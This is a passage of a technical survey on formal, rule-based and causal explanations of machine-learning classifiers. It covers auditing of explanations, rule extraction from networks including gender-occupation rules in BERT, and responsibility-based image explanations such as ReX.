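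In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) trace much of the difficulty to this effect. Finding a probabilistic explanation with no smaller one inside it is NP-hard even for decision trees, for which ordinary abductive explanations are easy to find. In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) settle for sets from which no single feature can be removed without losing the guarantee. For decision trees, they find such a set in polynomial time, and in their experiments most of these sets had no smaller explanation inside them. For linear models, Subercaseaux and colleagues find the smallest set efficiently by allowing a slight change in $\delta$, but their method needs the model's weights.

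Bassan and colleagues also show that the problem becomes easier if one set of features has to explain the whole model. They average the precision over all instances, and this average never falls as the set grows. For the lender under coin tosses, it is 53% with no features, 81% with income, 88% with income and collateral, and 100% with all three. If the average is over a fixed dataset, a polynomial-time method works for any black box, because querying each row once gives all the answers it needs. However, the result only names the features that matter overall, so it does not explain why a particular applicant was refused.

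### Checking someone else's explanations

A company may supply its own explanations with its decisions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask whether outsiders could detect invented ones. Their auditor receives a random sample of cases, each with a decision and an explanation, but cannot query the model with other cases. Each explanation consists of a region around the case and a simple rule that should reproduce the model's decisions there. The auditor must estimate what share of the explanations have rules that disagree with the model too often within their regions.

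The difficulty depends on how likely a random case is to fall into a region. If every region in the sample contains only the case it explains, all the explanations agree with the data, including any that the company made up. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call the probability for the smallest region the locality, $\lambda$, and prove that the number of cases an auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$. They also prove that this many cases are enough if the required accuracy stays the same. A rule with ten yes/no conditions, each true of half the applicants independently, covers one applicant in 1,024, so collecting 738 matching cases would take about 756,000 applicants.

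With many features, accurate explanations may have to be far more local than this. In one of their examples, the data lie on three concentric spheres, and the classifier puts the middle sphere in one class and the outer and inner spheres in the other. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation within a ball around the point either is wrong at least a sixth of the time or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, where $d$ is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one billionth of the data. They consider Anchors rules auditable on tables with few features. Their results do not cover SHAP, which does not specify a region.

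They conclude that an auditor needs more access to the model. Being able to submit chosen applications would already help a great deal in checking a given rule. The auditor could fix the rule's conditions and vary the other features, so every query would fall inside the rule's region. The 738 queries would then be enough for one rule regardless of its coverage, provided the auditor can generate realistic values for those features.

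Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also stress that passing such an audit is not enough to make a company's explanations trustworthy. When a decision has several true explanations, the company can still choose one that leaves out a feature it does not want to disclose.

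## Extracting rules for a whole model

The explanations in the previous sections each concern one decision, and their rules usually cover a small share of all inputs. Describing a model's general behavior requires rules that together predict all its decisions. An approach from the 1990s trains a decision tree to imitate the model.

### Growing a tree with extra queries

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) describes TREPAN, which builds a decision tree from a neural network's answers. Ordinary tree-building algorithms run short of data as the tree grows, because each split divides the examples among the branches. In one of the paper's datasets, about 273 of the 303 heart patients are available for training, and after four successive even splits only about 17 would remain in each branch. TREPAN therefore invents more patients who meet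 the conditions on the path to the branch and submits them to the network. It considers at least 1,000 cases before choosing a split.

TREPAN draws each feature of an invented patient independently, using that feature's distribution in the training data, so it can produce unrealistic combinations, as LORE's random draws can.

To decide which branch to split next, TREPAN estimates where the tree makes the most errors:

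$$f(N) = \text{reach}(N) \times \big(1 - \text{fidelity}(N)\big)$$

Here $\text{reach}(N)$ is the share of inputs that arrive at branch $N$, and $\text{fidelity}(N)$ is the share of those inputs on which the tree agrees with the network. Suppose a tree for the original lender has split on income, and coin tosses set the features. Half of the inputs reach the branch with income. If the tree predicts approval there, it agrees with the lender 75% of the time, so the branch scores 0.125. The branch without income scores 0 because the lender refuses everyone in it.

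A split can also combine several conditions by requiring at least $m$ of $n$ to hold. The lender's tree could split on income and then on "at least one of collateral and guarantor", which takes two splits instead of three. TREPAN stops splitting a branch when it estimates with confidence that nearly all inputs there get the same class. In the experiments, it also stopped once the tree had 15 splits.

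Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard algorithm that trains a tree directly on the data.

| Data | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Splits, C4.5 | Splits, TREPAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Gene promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
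| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were smaller and more accurate than C4.5's on all four datasets, although the accuracy difference on the promoter data was not statistically significant. The trees are less convincing as descriptions of the networks. On the promoter data, the tree disagreed with the network on one test case in seven. Because there are two classes, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so their accuracies imply that the tree was right and the network wrong on about 5.7% of cases. The network was wrong on only 9.4% of cases, so an auditor who studied the tree to find the network's errors would have missed about 60% of them.

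### Learning rules from counterexamples

TREPAN cannot check whether its finished tree matches the model on inputs it never tried. Dana Angluin's theory of exact learning adds a type of query that does this. An ordinary query, called a membership query, submits one input and gets its class. An equivalence query submits a whole set of rules, and the reply either confirms that they match the model on every input or gives a counterexample, an input on which they differ.

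*Learning Conjunctions of Horn Clauses* (Angluin, Frazier and Pitt, 1992) shows how to learn Horn rules with these two types of query. A Horn rule has any number of conditions, joined by "and", and at most one conclusion. For example, $a \wedge b \rightarrow c$ means an approved input with $a$ and $b$ must also have $c$. A rule without a conclusion, written $a \wedge b \rightarrow \bot$, means the model never approves an input with both $a$ and $b$. The method assumes that the model approves exactly the inputs that satisfy some set of Horn rules.

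Their worked example has two rules over four features. The rules could be those of a new lender that requires collateral (C) for a large loan (L) to a self-employed applicant (S), and insurance (I) for a large loan with collateral. We can write them as LS → C and LC → I.

The learner starts with no rules, so it predicts approval for everyone. If a counterexample is an application the lender refuses, the learner compares it with each stored refusal and forms a smaller application from the features present in both. If the lender also refuses the smaller application, the learner replaces the stored refusal with it. If no replacement is possible, the learner stores the new refusal. It then proposes every rule that would exclude a stored refusal. Each rule's conditions are the features present in that refusal, and its conclusion is either an absent feature or ⊥. If a counterexample is an approval,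 the learner deletes the rules that the approval violates.

One possible run looks like this, with the features in the order L, S, C, I:

| Counterexample | Lender's decision | Membership query | Rules afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1,1,1,0) | refuse | none | LSC → I, LSC → ⊥ |
| (1,1,1,1) | approve | none | LSC → I |
| (1,1,0,1) | refuse | (1,1,0,0): refuse | LS → C, LS → I, LS → ⊥ |
| (1,1,1,1) | approve | none | LS → C, LS → I |
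| (1,0,1,0) | refuse | (1,0,0,0): approve | LS → C, LS → I, LS → ⊥, LC → S, LC → I, LC → ⊥ |
| (1,1,1,1) | approve | none | LS → C, LS → I, LC → S, LC → I |
| (1,0,1,1) | approve | none | LS → C, LS → I, LC → I |

The eighth equivalence query confirms the rules. LS → I is redundant because it follows from the other two. The first membership query let the learner shorten a rule's conditions from LSC to LS. The second showed that a large loan alone is acceptable, so the refusals of (1,1,0,0) and (1,0,1,0) needed separate rules.

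Angluin and colleagues show that the learner can fail if it simply trims each refusal by removing one feature at a time, as methods for single decisions do. In their example, trimming turns an input that violates an undiscovered rule into one that violates a rule the learner already has. The learner can then receive the same counterexample forever without finding the missing rule.

For $m$ rules and $n$ features, an improved version of the algorithm makes at most $m^2(n+1)$ membership queries and on the order of $mn$ equivalence queries. With ten rules and 100 features, that means at most 10,100 membership queries and 2,011 equivalence queries, although there are $2^{100}$ possible inputs. No polynomial-time algorithm can learn all sets of Horn rules with only one of the two query types. An equivalence query immediately returns the hidden exception from the previous section. But an interface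 that classifies one input at a time cannot answer equivalence queries.

### A neural network as the teacher

*Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models* (Blum, Koudijs and colleagues, 2023) adapts the algorithm to neural networks. It replaces each equivalence query with a batch of random inputs. If the rules and the network disagree on one of these inputs, that input becomes the counterexample. If they agree on the whole batch, the learner stops. As with Anchors, passing this test does not rule out counterexamples. Rules that disagree with the network on 1% of inputs would pass a test of 300 random inputs about 5% of the time.

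Another obstacle is that a network's decisions rarely follow Horn rules exactly. A model that follows such rules and approves two inputs must also approve the input with only the features they share. The original lender violates this condition because it approves (1,1,0) and (1,0,1) but refuses (1,0,0), the applicant with only an income. The algorithm would propose that income requires collateral, that income requires a guarantor, and that nobody with an income gets a loan. The two approvals refute all three rules. (1,0,0) can then return as a counterexample, so the algorithm may never stop.

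Blum and colleagues therefore look for the Horn envelope, the set of all Horn rules that the approved inputs obey. For the lender, this is the single rule that an approved applicant must have an income. It leaves out the requirement for collateral or a guarantor, because a Horn rule cannot have "or" in its conclusion. The result also depends on which class the rules describe. The lender's refusals do follow Horn rules, since no refused applicant has both an income and collateral, or both an income and a guarantor.

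To avoid the endless loop, the adapted algorithm checks whether the approvals it has seen rule out every Horn rule that could exclude a given refusal. If they do, it adds a special rule that excludes only that input. For (1,0,0), the special rule is "income requires collateral or a guarantor", which happens to complete the lender's policy. If the form had 20 more features that the lender ignored, there would be $2^{20}$ such refusals, and each might need its own special rule. With $h$ rules in the envelope and $k$ such refusals, the algorithm makes at most on the order of $n(h+k)$ equivalence queries. Blum and colleagues prove that learning envelopes in polynomial time is as hard as learning arbitrary logical formulas, which nobody knows how to do quickly.

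A guarantee that the rules are right about most inputs can also mean very little. Borchmann, Hanika and Obiedkov (2018), in *Probably approximately correct learning of Horn envelopes from queries*, point out that if the true rules allow very few inputs, a single rule that allows none is almost always right. Their stricter test requires the learned rules to imply the same features as the envelope does, starting from nearly any randomly chosen set of features. Their algorithm needs an expert who can answer questions such as "does every case with $a$ also have $b$?" For a black box, answering this would require checking all inputs with $a$.

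### Occupation and gender in language models

Blum and colleagues tested their method on the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019 that fill in a missing word. The models had to supply the first word of sentences like "[blank] was born [period] in [continent] and is a [occupation]". There were five periods, nine continents and ten occupations, and the period, continent or occupation could also be unknown.

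Each membership query described a person, including their gender. The method left the gender out of the sentence it gave the model and checked whether the model preferred the matching pronoun, "He" or "She". The rule "nurse ∧ male → ⊥" therefore means the model did not prefer "He" for nurses.

With a limit of 200 equivalence queries, five rules appeared in all ten runs for all four models. They excluded male nurses and female priests, mathematicians, footballers and bankers. Rules for both large models also excluded male dancers. Some rules included exceptions, such as "lawyer ∧ female → Australia", which appeared in all ten runs for BERT-large and meant that the model preferred "She" for a lawyer only if the sentence mentioned Australia.

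These rules record only which pronoun was more likely, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. They also depend on the wording. Blum and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing the tense of such a sentence altered the associations between gender and occupation.

The experiment was small enough to check exhaustively, since the template allows only 6 × 10 × 11 = 660 different sentences, even with the unknown values included. One run with 200 equivalence queries took between 12 and 16 hours, while querying every sentence once would probably have taken minutes.

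Because of the limit on equivalence queries, the rules came without a guarantee of fidelity. Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, provide one for decision trees in a similar experiment with the same four models. The idea is to make so many random queries that a bad tree is unlikely to fit them all. A tree that is wrong about more than 20% of inputs matches $m$ random queries with a probability of at most $0.8^m$. If $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of possible trees, the chance that any bad tree matches every query is at most

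$$|\mathcal{H}| \times 0.8^m$$

Ozaki and colleagues count about 31 billion trees with three splits over their 22 features. With that many trees, the chance falls below 10% after 119 queries. Their own formula is slightly more conservative and gives 124. It also covers trees that make a few mistakes on the sample, and gives 401 queries for 18 splits and up to five mistakes.

Their template allows only 360 sentences, so querying the model on every one would take fewer than 401 queries. But the formula does not depend on the number of possible inputs, so the method would save queries with a larger template.

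A fidelity of 80% is also a weak guarantee for a study of bias. The template has eight occupations, each in 12.5% of the sentences, so a tree could be wrong about every sentence for one occupation and still meet the standard. In the trees Ozaki and colleagues extracted, occupation was the most important feature, and the most frequent rule was that nurses are female.

### Automata from sequence classifiers

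Membership and equivalence queries can also extract rules from a classifier of sequences, such as a recurrent neural network that accepts some strings and rejects others. The extracted rules form a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states, reads one symbol at a time and may change state after each. Angluin's L* algorithm finds the states by comparing how different beginnings of a string affect its classification.

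Suppose a network accepts strings of a's and b's that contain an even number of a's. It accepts the empty string and "b" but rejects "a". Appending an "a" to each string reverses all three answers. The empty string and "b" behave alike, so L* assigns them to one state and "a" to another. It then checks the two-state automaton with an equivalence query. If a state combines beginnings that behave differently, the counterexample supplies an ending that the network accepts after one beginning and rejects after another.

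With a neural network, the learner again has to test random strings in place of equivalence queries. If the network accepts exactly the strings with equally many a's and b's, no finite automaton can match it on strings of every length, because the automaton would have to count without limit. The learner keeps adding states until the tests find no counterexample or someone stops it.

### Copying a model from its counterfactuals

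Some interfaces return more than a class. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) assumes that each query also returns an optimal counterfactual, the closest input with a different class. Every input closer to the query must therefore have the query's class. For example, if the closest approved input to a refused applicant differs only by having an income 2,000 higher, no smaller change in income would have led to approval. Counterfactuals from LORE do not guarantee this, because they are close to the query but not necessarily the closest.

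The paper uses these answers to reconstruct decision trees and tree ensembles, such as random forests, so that the copy makes the same decision as the original on every input. It compares the number of queries this takes with the fewest that someone who already knew the model would need. It treats such reconstruction as an attack, so a company that explains its decisions with exact counterfactuals may be letting others copy its model.

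### Merging explanations of single decisions

Abductive explanations of single decisions can also describe the whole model when combined. The original lender's four explanations, two for approvals and two for refusals, together reproduce all eight decisions. Unlike sample-based explanations, abductive explanations cannot contradict one another.

However, there may be far too many rules. If a model approves anyone with at least 11 of 21 features, it has 352,716 different rules for approval alone. A short description then has to be approximate.

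*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* uses a decision tree to merge the explanations. It explains a model called Simple Graph Convolution, which classifies linked items, such as scientific papers that cite one another. The model assigns each paper to a topic using the words in that paper and in papers up to two links away. The method needs the model's weights and the full network of links, so it does not work for a black box.

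The weights make it easy to check whether a set $S$ of word occurrences is sufficient. Let $\delta_i$ be the amount that occurrence $i$ adds to the lead of the predicted topic over a rival. The smallest possible lead is

$$\sum_{i \in S} \delta_i + \sum_{i \notin S} \min(0, \delta_i)$$

since the worst case removes every helpful word outside $S$ and keeps every harmful one. If three words contribute 5, 2 and −3, the first is sufficient by itself, because the lead is still 2 in the worst case. The method starts with all the words and drops those it can do without. It considers only the removal of words, so adding a new one could still change the topic.

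The explanations name particular papers, which makes them hard to generalise. The method therefore records only which words occur in an explanation and how many links away they are. It trains a decision tree on these records to predict the model's output, and each path through the tree gives a rule. The paper compares the result with LogicXGNN, an earlier method for extracting rules from graph networks.

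| Data | Items | Fidelity | Rules | LogicXGNN fidelity | LogicXGNN rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 2,708 | 90.7% | 77 | 78.6% | 318 |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 83.5% | 72 | 76.6% | 445 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 99.9% | 31 | 69.7% | 153 |

On PubMed, the ten most widely applicable rules covered 98.8% of the items. The merged rules are much easier to read than the individual PubMed explanations, which had a median of 292 word occurrences and a maximum of 45,288.

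But these fidelity figures are probably too favourable. Applying a rule to a new item requires first computing the item's explanation, which depends on the model's prediction. The explanation can then reveal the answer that the tree is supposed to predict. With only two topics, any word left in the explanation would reveal it, because the method drops every word that counts against the predicted topic. With three or more topics, a word can favour the predicted topic over one rival and not another, so it reveals the prediction less directly. LogicXGNN's rules test an item's surroundings and its internal representation in the model, neither of which requires the prediction, so the comparison is uneven.

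## Causal explanations of single decisions

Logical rules show an applicant which feature values guarantee or predict a decision. A causal explanation also shows how much each value mattered. It draws on the theory of actual causation, which deals with what caused a particular event, such as one forest fire, rather than what tends to cause forest fires in general. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl formalized this theory mathematically in the early 2000s.

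### The classifier as a two-level model

A causal model consists of variables and equations, and each equation determines one variable's value from the values of others. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and overrides its equation. The context is whatever outside the model fixes the starting values.

For the original lender, the upper level contains the three features and the lower level contains the decision. The application form supplies the context. The classifier itself is the equation for the decision, and it doesn't need to be written down because each query returns its value for one input. Submitting (0,1,1) in place of (1,1,1) is an intervention that sets income to 0 and leaves the other features unchanged.

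For a photograph, Chockler and colleagues use one variable per pixel, which is 1 if the pixel keeps its original colour and 0 if the masking value replaces it. The output variable is 1 if the network gives the partly masked picture the same class as the original. This makes the photograph a yes/no problem like the lender's, but with far more features.

Both models assume that the features are causally independent, meaning that changing one of them never changes another.

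### Actual causes and responsibility

The simplest test of a cause is whether removing it would have changed the outcome. Income passes this test for the approval of (1,1,1). Collateral and the guarantor each fail because the other would have been enough, even though the applicant needed one of the two.

Halpern's later version of the definition, which Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, apply to images, solves this by letting several values form a cause together. Let $O$ be 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not. The values $y$ of a set of variables $Y$ are an actual cause of the outcome if both the values and the outcome occurred, and if there are other values $y'$ such that

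$$O(Y = y',\ W = w) = 0$$

In words, changing $Y$ prevents the outcome while other variables $W$, if any, keep their actual values $w$. Finally, no smaller subset of $Y$ may meet this condition.

In a two-level model with independent features, the other features keep their values anyway, so $W$ makes no difference. In this model, the actual causes of the lender's approval are the same as its two contrastive explanations, {income} and {collateral, guarantor}.

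*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) adds a measure of a cause's strength, the degree of responsibility, and introduces it with an election. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, a single voter could change the result only if five others first switched sides, making it 6–5. The degree of responsibility is $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the least number of other votes that must change before the voter's own vote is decisive, so each of the 11 voters has a responsibility of 1/6. After a 6–5 win, each of the winner's six voters has a responsibility of 1.

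For the lender, $k$ is 0 for income and 1 for each of the other two features.

| Feature | Changes needed first | Responsibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income | none | 1 |
| Collateral | remove the guarantor | 1/2 |
| Guarantor | remove the collateral | 1/2 |

A feature that the model does not use has a responsibility of 0. The three numbers add up to 2, so they are not shares of the decision. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) also notes that the measure does not behave like a probability. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), it agrees, at least qualitatively, with how people assign responsibility.

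Computing responsibility exactly can take many queries. With 30 yes/no features, showing that a feature's responsibility is no higher than 1/6 means checking all 27,841 ways of changing up to four of the other 29 features before changing the feature itself.

### Causes as diagnoses

In *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, Bertossi (2026) connects actual causes with consistency-based diagnosis, an approach to finding faults that Raymond Reiter worked on in the 1980s. The approach starts from a description of how each component of a system behaves when it works correctly, and an observation that contradicts the description. A diagnosis is a set of components that we can assume to be faulty to remove the contradiction.

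Bertossi's example is a circuit in which an AND gate feeds an OR gate. The OR gate's other input is 1, so the circuit should output 1, but it outputs 0. This output is possible if the OR gate is faulty, but not if only the AND gate is, because a working OR gate would output 1 whatever the AND gate does. The OR gate therefore has a responsibility of 1, and the AND gate has a responsibility of 0.

To explain a classifier's decision, Bertossi assumes that the classifier works correctly and that its inputs may be abnormal. Suppose the lender should have refused (1,1,1). Declaring a feature "abnormal" flips its value, and the minimal sets of flips that produce a refusal, called diagnoses, are {income} and {collateral, guarantor}. A feature's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest diagnosis that contains it, which again gives 1 for income and 1/2 each for collateral and guarantor.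 The procedure needs only the classifier's outputs.

Bertossi states without proof that actual causes match the members of minimal diagnoses when the description doesn't specify how a faulty component behaves. With such descriptions, adding a component to a diagnosis always gives another diagnosis. Bertossi notes that the description used for classifiers does specify this behavior, since an abnormal feature takes the opposite value, and covers this case only with an example.

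The match can fail there. For example, a lender might refuse only (0,1,1) and (0,0,0). For the approved applicant (1,1,1), the only minimal diagnosis is {income}, and having an income guarantees approval. If the applicant loses both income and collateral, the lender still approves (0,0,1), but losing the guarantor as well leads to a refusal. By the formula $1/(k+1)$, the guarantor therefore has a responsibility of 1/3, although it appears in no abductive or contrastive explanation. Halpern's later definition gives it 0, because changing income alone, which is part of the change to all three features, already overturns the approval. For classifiers that are not monotone, an auditor therefore has to say which definition a responsibility score uses.

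Bertossi hopes that each field can borrow the other's algorithms, as has already happened with explanations of database queries. The paper covers only yes/no features, and even with these, computing responsibility remains intractable in general.

### ReX, step by step

A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for the image network ResNet50, has 50,176 features, so nobody can try every combination. ReX works with blocks of pixels instead and refines them:

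1. It cuts the picture at random into four rectangles.
2. It queries the network with every combination of visible rectangles and masks the rest. There are 15 combinations with at least one visible rectangle, and one of them is the original picture, so this takes 14 new queries.
3. It gives each rectangle a responsibility of $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the least number of other rectangles it has to mask before masking this one changes the class.
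4. It takes the smallest combination that keeps the original class and cuts its rectangles into four again. If the combination contains two rectangles, ReX keeps one of them visible while it subdivides the other, and then swaps them. It stops when a rectangle has fewer than ten pixels or when all four have the same responsibility.
5. It starts again with a new random cut, 20 times in all, because one cut can be uninformative. If the important object is in the middle of the picture, for example, all four quarters may matter equally. ReX spreads each rectangle's responsibility evenly over its pixels and combines the results into a ranking.
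6. It masks the whole picture and restores the pixels in order of responsibility until the original class returns. The restored pixels are the explanation.

In one photograph, a person stands in front of a bus. The responsibility map was crude after a single starting cut. After 100 starting cuts, its main peak was around the rear tyre, which was enough by itself for ResNet50 to classify the image as a bus. The front tyre was enough only when combined with a small piece of the rear one.

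Chockler and colleagues show that the number of queries grows at most linearly with the number of pixels. In a favourable case, where the cuts are even and one rectangle is enough at every level, seven rounds bring the rectangles below ten pixels. The 20 starting cuts then take about 2,000 queries, and step 6 as written needs one more query for each restored pixel.

The paper defines responsibility inconsistently. Its formal definition gives a pixel 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient set that contains it, while the algorithm uses the rule in step 3. In an example where the classification requires both rectangles on the left, the paper gives each a responsibility of 0.5, which matches the formal definition. The rule in step 3 would give each 1, since masking either one alone changes the class.

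The choice between the definition and the rule in step 3 can affect the explanation. With 0 as the masking value, the definition gives all three of the lender's features a score of 1/2, because each belongs to a sufficient set of two. ReX might then restore collateral, guarantor and income in that order and include all three in the explanation. The rule ranks income first, so two features are enough. The definition works better for a model that approves anyone with A, or with both B and C, because it ranks A first, while the rule gives all three features 1/2.

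### How ReX compares with other tools

Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with eight other tools on three networks and four sets of photographs. The other tools also rank pixels, so the researchers applied step 6 to every ranking and measured how much of the picture had to be restored. The table gives the average share for photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection.

| Tool | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNext |
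| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM (uses the network's internal layers) | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| RISE (averages over random masks) | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% |
| KernelSHAP (estimates SHAP scores) | 66.9% | 54.8% | 43.6% |

ReX had the smallest explanations in all 12 combinations of network and dataset. It is also the only one of these tools designed to find small sufficient sets, so this measure suits it.

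The results on other measures were mixed. Insertion measures how quickly the network's confidence in the class rises as pixels are restored in ranked order. ReX had the best average in seven of the 12 combinations, but LIME beat it on all four datasets with ViT. On one dataset with outlines drawn by people, 64% of ReX's explanation for ResNet50 lay inside the object, twice the share of the next best tool. On another such dataset, ReX's share was 62%, lower than those of Grad-CAM and LIME. The paper's conclusion that ReX was superior on the remaining measures is therefore too strong.

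In a further test, Chockler and colleagues pasted black patches onto photographs without changing their class. For ResNet50, 97% of ReX's explanation lay outside the patch. But KernelSHAP reached 92% with explanations that covered two thirds of the picture, so a high score on this test does not require much precision.

ReX did poorly on some Deletion scores, which are better the faster the classifier's confidence falls as the highest-ranked pixels are removed. Chockler and colleagues object that this measure assumes a single explanation. One photograph of a starfish contains four separate regions, each enough for the classifier to answer "starfish". If a ranking correctly gives weight to all four, confidence falls only after pixels have been removed from every region, so the ranking gets a bad score.

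ReX took about 6 seconds per picture, including the extraction of the explanation. Grad-CAM took about 4, nearly all of it for the extraction.

### Sufficient, necessary and complete explanations

ReX looks for a set of pixels that is sufficient for the network to produce the class. Kelly and Chockler add sets that are necessary for that class, and sets that are both sufficient and necessary. In each case, no smaller subset may meet the same condition.

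| Kind | Condition | For the lender's approval of (1,1,1), with masking value 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sufficient | Masking everything else keeps the class | {income, collateral}, {income, guarantor} |
| Necessary | Masking the set changes the class | {income}, {collateral, guarantor} |
| Complete | Both | {income, collateral}, {income, guarantor} |

The lender's sufficient sets happen to be complete. Those in the starfish photograph are not, because masking one region leaves three others that still produce the answer. A complete explanation has to include something from each of the four regions.

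Researchers disagree about whether an explanation must do this. Suppose three people can vote for a candidate and one vote is enough to win. Chockler and Halpern count one person's vote as an explanation of the victory, because it guarantees the result and is part of an actual cause of it. An earlier definition by Mothilal and colleagues accepts only all three votes together. If a network recognises a cat by its ears and nose, by its tail and hind paws, or by its front paws and fur, Chockler and Halpern accept each of these as an explanation, while the earlier definition accepts only all of them combined.

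Masking a complete explanation also shows how the network classifies the rest of the picture. ResNet50 labelled one monkey a colobus, but with the complete explanation masked, it changed the label to "guenon", another kind of monkey. The explanation was mainly the muzzle, so the network apparently used the muzzle to distinguish the two.

These definitions consider only the network's top class, even when its confidence is very low. ResNet50 classified a picture as a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6, but classified the sufficient set for that picture as a washbasin with a confidence of only 0.04. Kelly and Chockler therefore let the user require at least a fraction $\delta$ of the original confidence. A complete explanation of the washbasin reached 0.757, higher than the confidence for the whole picture. To return to 0.6, their method had to add "adjustment pixels", which lowered the confidence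 even though the network also classified them as a washbasin on their own. The final explanation covered 82% of the picture.

In tests, sufficient sets from ReX's ranking averaged about 4% of the picture, while complete sets that reproduce the network's original confidence averaged about 53%. A small sufficient set therefore leaves out much of what determines that confidence. Computing all the sets took an average of about 6 seconds per image for ResNet50 and about 16 seconds for the Swin network. The method moves down the ranking and tests two pictures at each step, one with only the top pixels visible and one with only those pixels masked. The resulting explanations are approximate and may contain unnecessary pixels. The method also needs the network's confidence, which an interface may not reveal.

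### The ladybug that became a newt

In Kelly and Chockler's ladybug photograph, restoring a few pixels to a sufficient set changed ResNet50's classification from "ladybug" to "eft", a young newt. (The paper gives the number of pixels as 10 in one place and 20 in another.) With the whole photograph visible, the classification was "ladybug" again, with a confidence of 0.46.

If a classifier is monotone, restoring more of the original image never changes its output from the original class to another. ResNet50 is not monotone, so calling a set of pixels "sufficient" means only that they produce the class when all other pixels are masked.

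The example also shows why exact explanations are hard to compute. One query can confirm that a set of pixels is sufficient, but it is hard to show that no smaller set inside it is also sufficient. If the classifier is monotone, testing the removal of each pixel on its own is enough. Otherwise, removing any one pixel might change the class even though removing ten together would not, so a set of 20 pixels has over a million subsets to check. Chockler and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given set is an explanation is co-NP-complete.

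Sufficient and necessary sets may not overlap. Given only the ladybug's sufficient pixels and the few added ones, the network outputs "eft". Masking all the other pixels therefore changes the class, so those other pixels contain a necessary explanation that shares no pixel with the sufficient one. This cannot happen with abductive and contrastive explanations, because every abductive explanation shares a feature with every contrastive one.

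### Are causal explanations the same as abductive ones?

Kelly and Chockler claim that causal explanations are equivalent to abductive explanations and have all their formal properties. They also claim that a black-box method can compute causal explanations efficiently for image classifiers. The ladybug's sufficient pixels are not an abductive explanation, because the network assigns a different class to a picture that contains them. Whether the two kinds of explanation are equivalent depends on which inputs the explanation has to hold for.

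| Masked pixels may be | What passing the test guarantees |
| --- | --- |
| All at the masking value | The class of one masked picture |
| Each at either its original colour or the masking value | The class of every partial masking of this picture |
| At the values from several chosen maskings | The class under those maskings |
| At any value | The class of every possible input, as for an abductive explanation |

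The theorem applies only to the last row. A pixel with three colour channels of 256 levels has almost 16.8 million possible colours, and partial masking with one masking value uses two of them. ReX's final check of each candidate set covers only the first row.

For the lender's approval of (1,1,1), the second and fourth rows coincide because the eight partial maskings, with 0 as the masking value, are all the possible inputs. The rows differ for the refusal of (0,1,1). Masking can remove the collateral and the guarantor but cannot add an income, so the lender refuses every partial masking, and the empty set counts as a sufficient explanation under masking. The abductive explanation is "no income", because an applicant with the same collateral and guarantor and an income would get the loan.

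In general, a set that passes the stricter test contains one that passes the single query, as "no income" contains the empty set. Kelly and Chockler state this relation in reverse, but the refusal is a counterexample. They also equate sufficient explanations with contrastive ones, but the two match only if the fully masked input is the instance being explained. {Income, collateral} is a smallest change that turns the refusal of (0,0,0) into an approval. The contrastive explanations of the approval of (1,1,1) are the necessary sets, {income} and {collateral, guarantor}.

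The theorem therefore shows that the two traditions can express the same concept. It does not show that the sets ReX computes have the guarantee of an abductive explanation, and ReX computes them quickly because it does not establish that guarantee. Chockler and colleagues argue against requiring it for images. They write that sets which fix the class regardless of the other pixels give much less intuitive results, and they cite the explanations that Anchors produces for images.

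Chockler and Halpern make the choice of inputs explicit by defining an explanation relative to a set of contexts, much as Cooper and Amgoud define theirs relative to a set of constraints. This helps to explain an absence, such as a brain scan that a network labels "no tumour". If the network gives a fully masked scan the same label, the single-query test returns the empty set. Ranking pixels does not help, because a tumour could appear anywhere in the brain. A test based on probability does not help either, because tumours are so rare that fixing almost any pixel leaves "no tumour" overwhelmingly likely.

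Chockler and Halpern solve this by considering only scans of patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour, and by requiring a probability very close to 1. The explanation then has to include pixels from all the likely sites. If doctors know the smallest size a tumour can have, a net of healthy pixels with gaps smaller than that would also be enough. Chockler and Halpern propose this as a definition and do not test it on a network.

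### When features depend on each other

The two-level model leaves out any influence of one feature on another. Suppose an applicant with an income and collateral but no guarantor gets the loan. The lender refuses (1,0,0), so collateral has a responsibility of 1. But suppose a friend would have acted as guarantor if the applicant had lacked collateral. Without the collateral, the application would then have been (1,0,1), which the lender would have approved.

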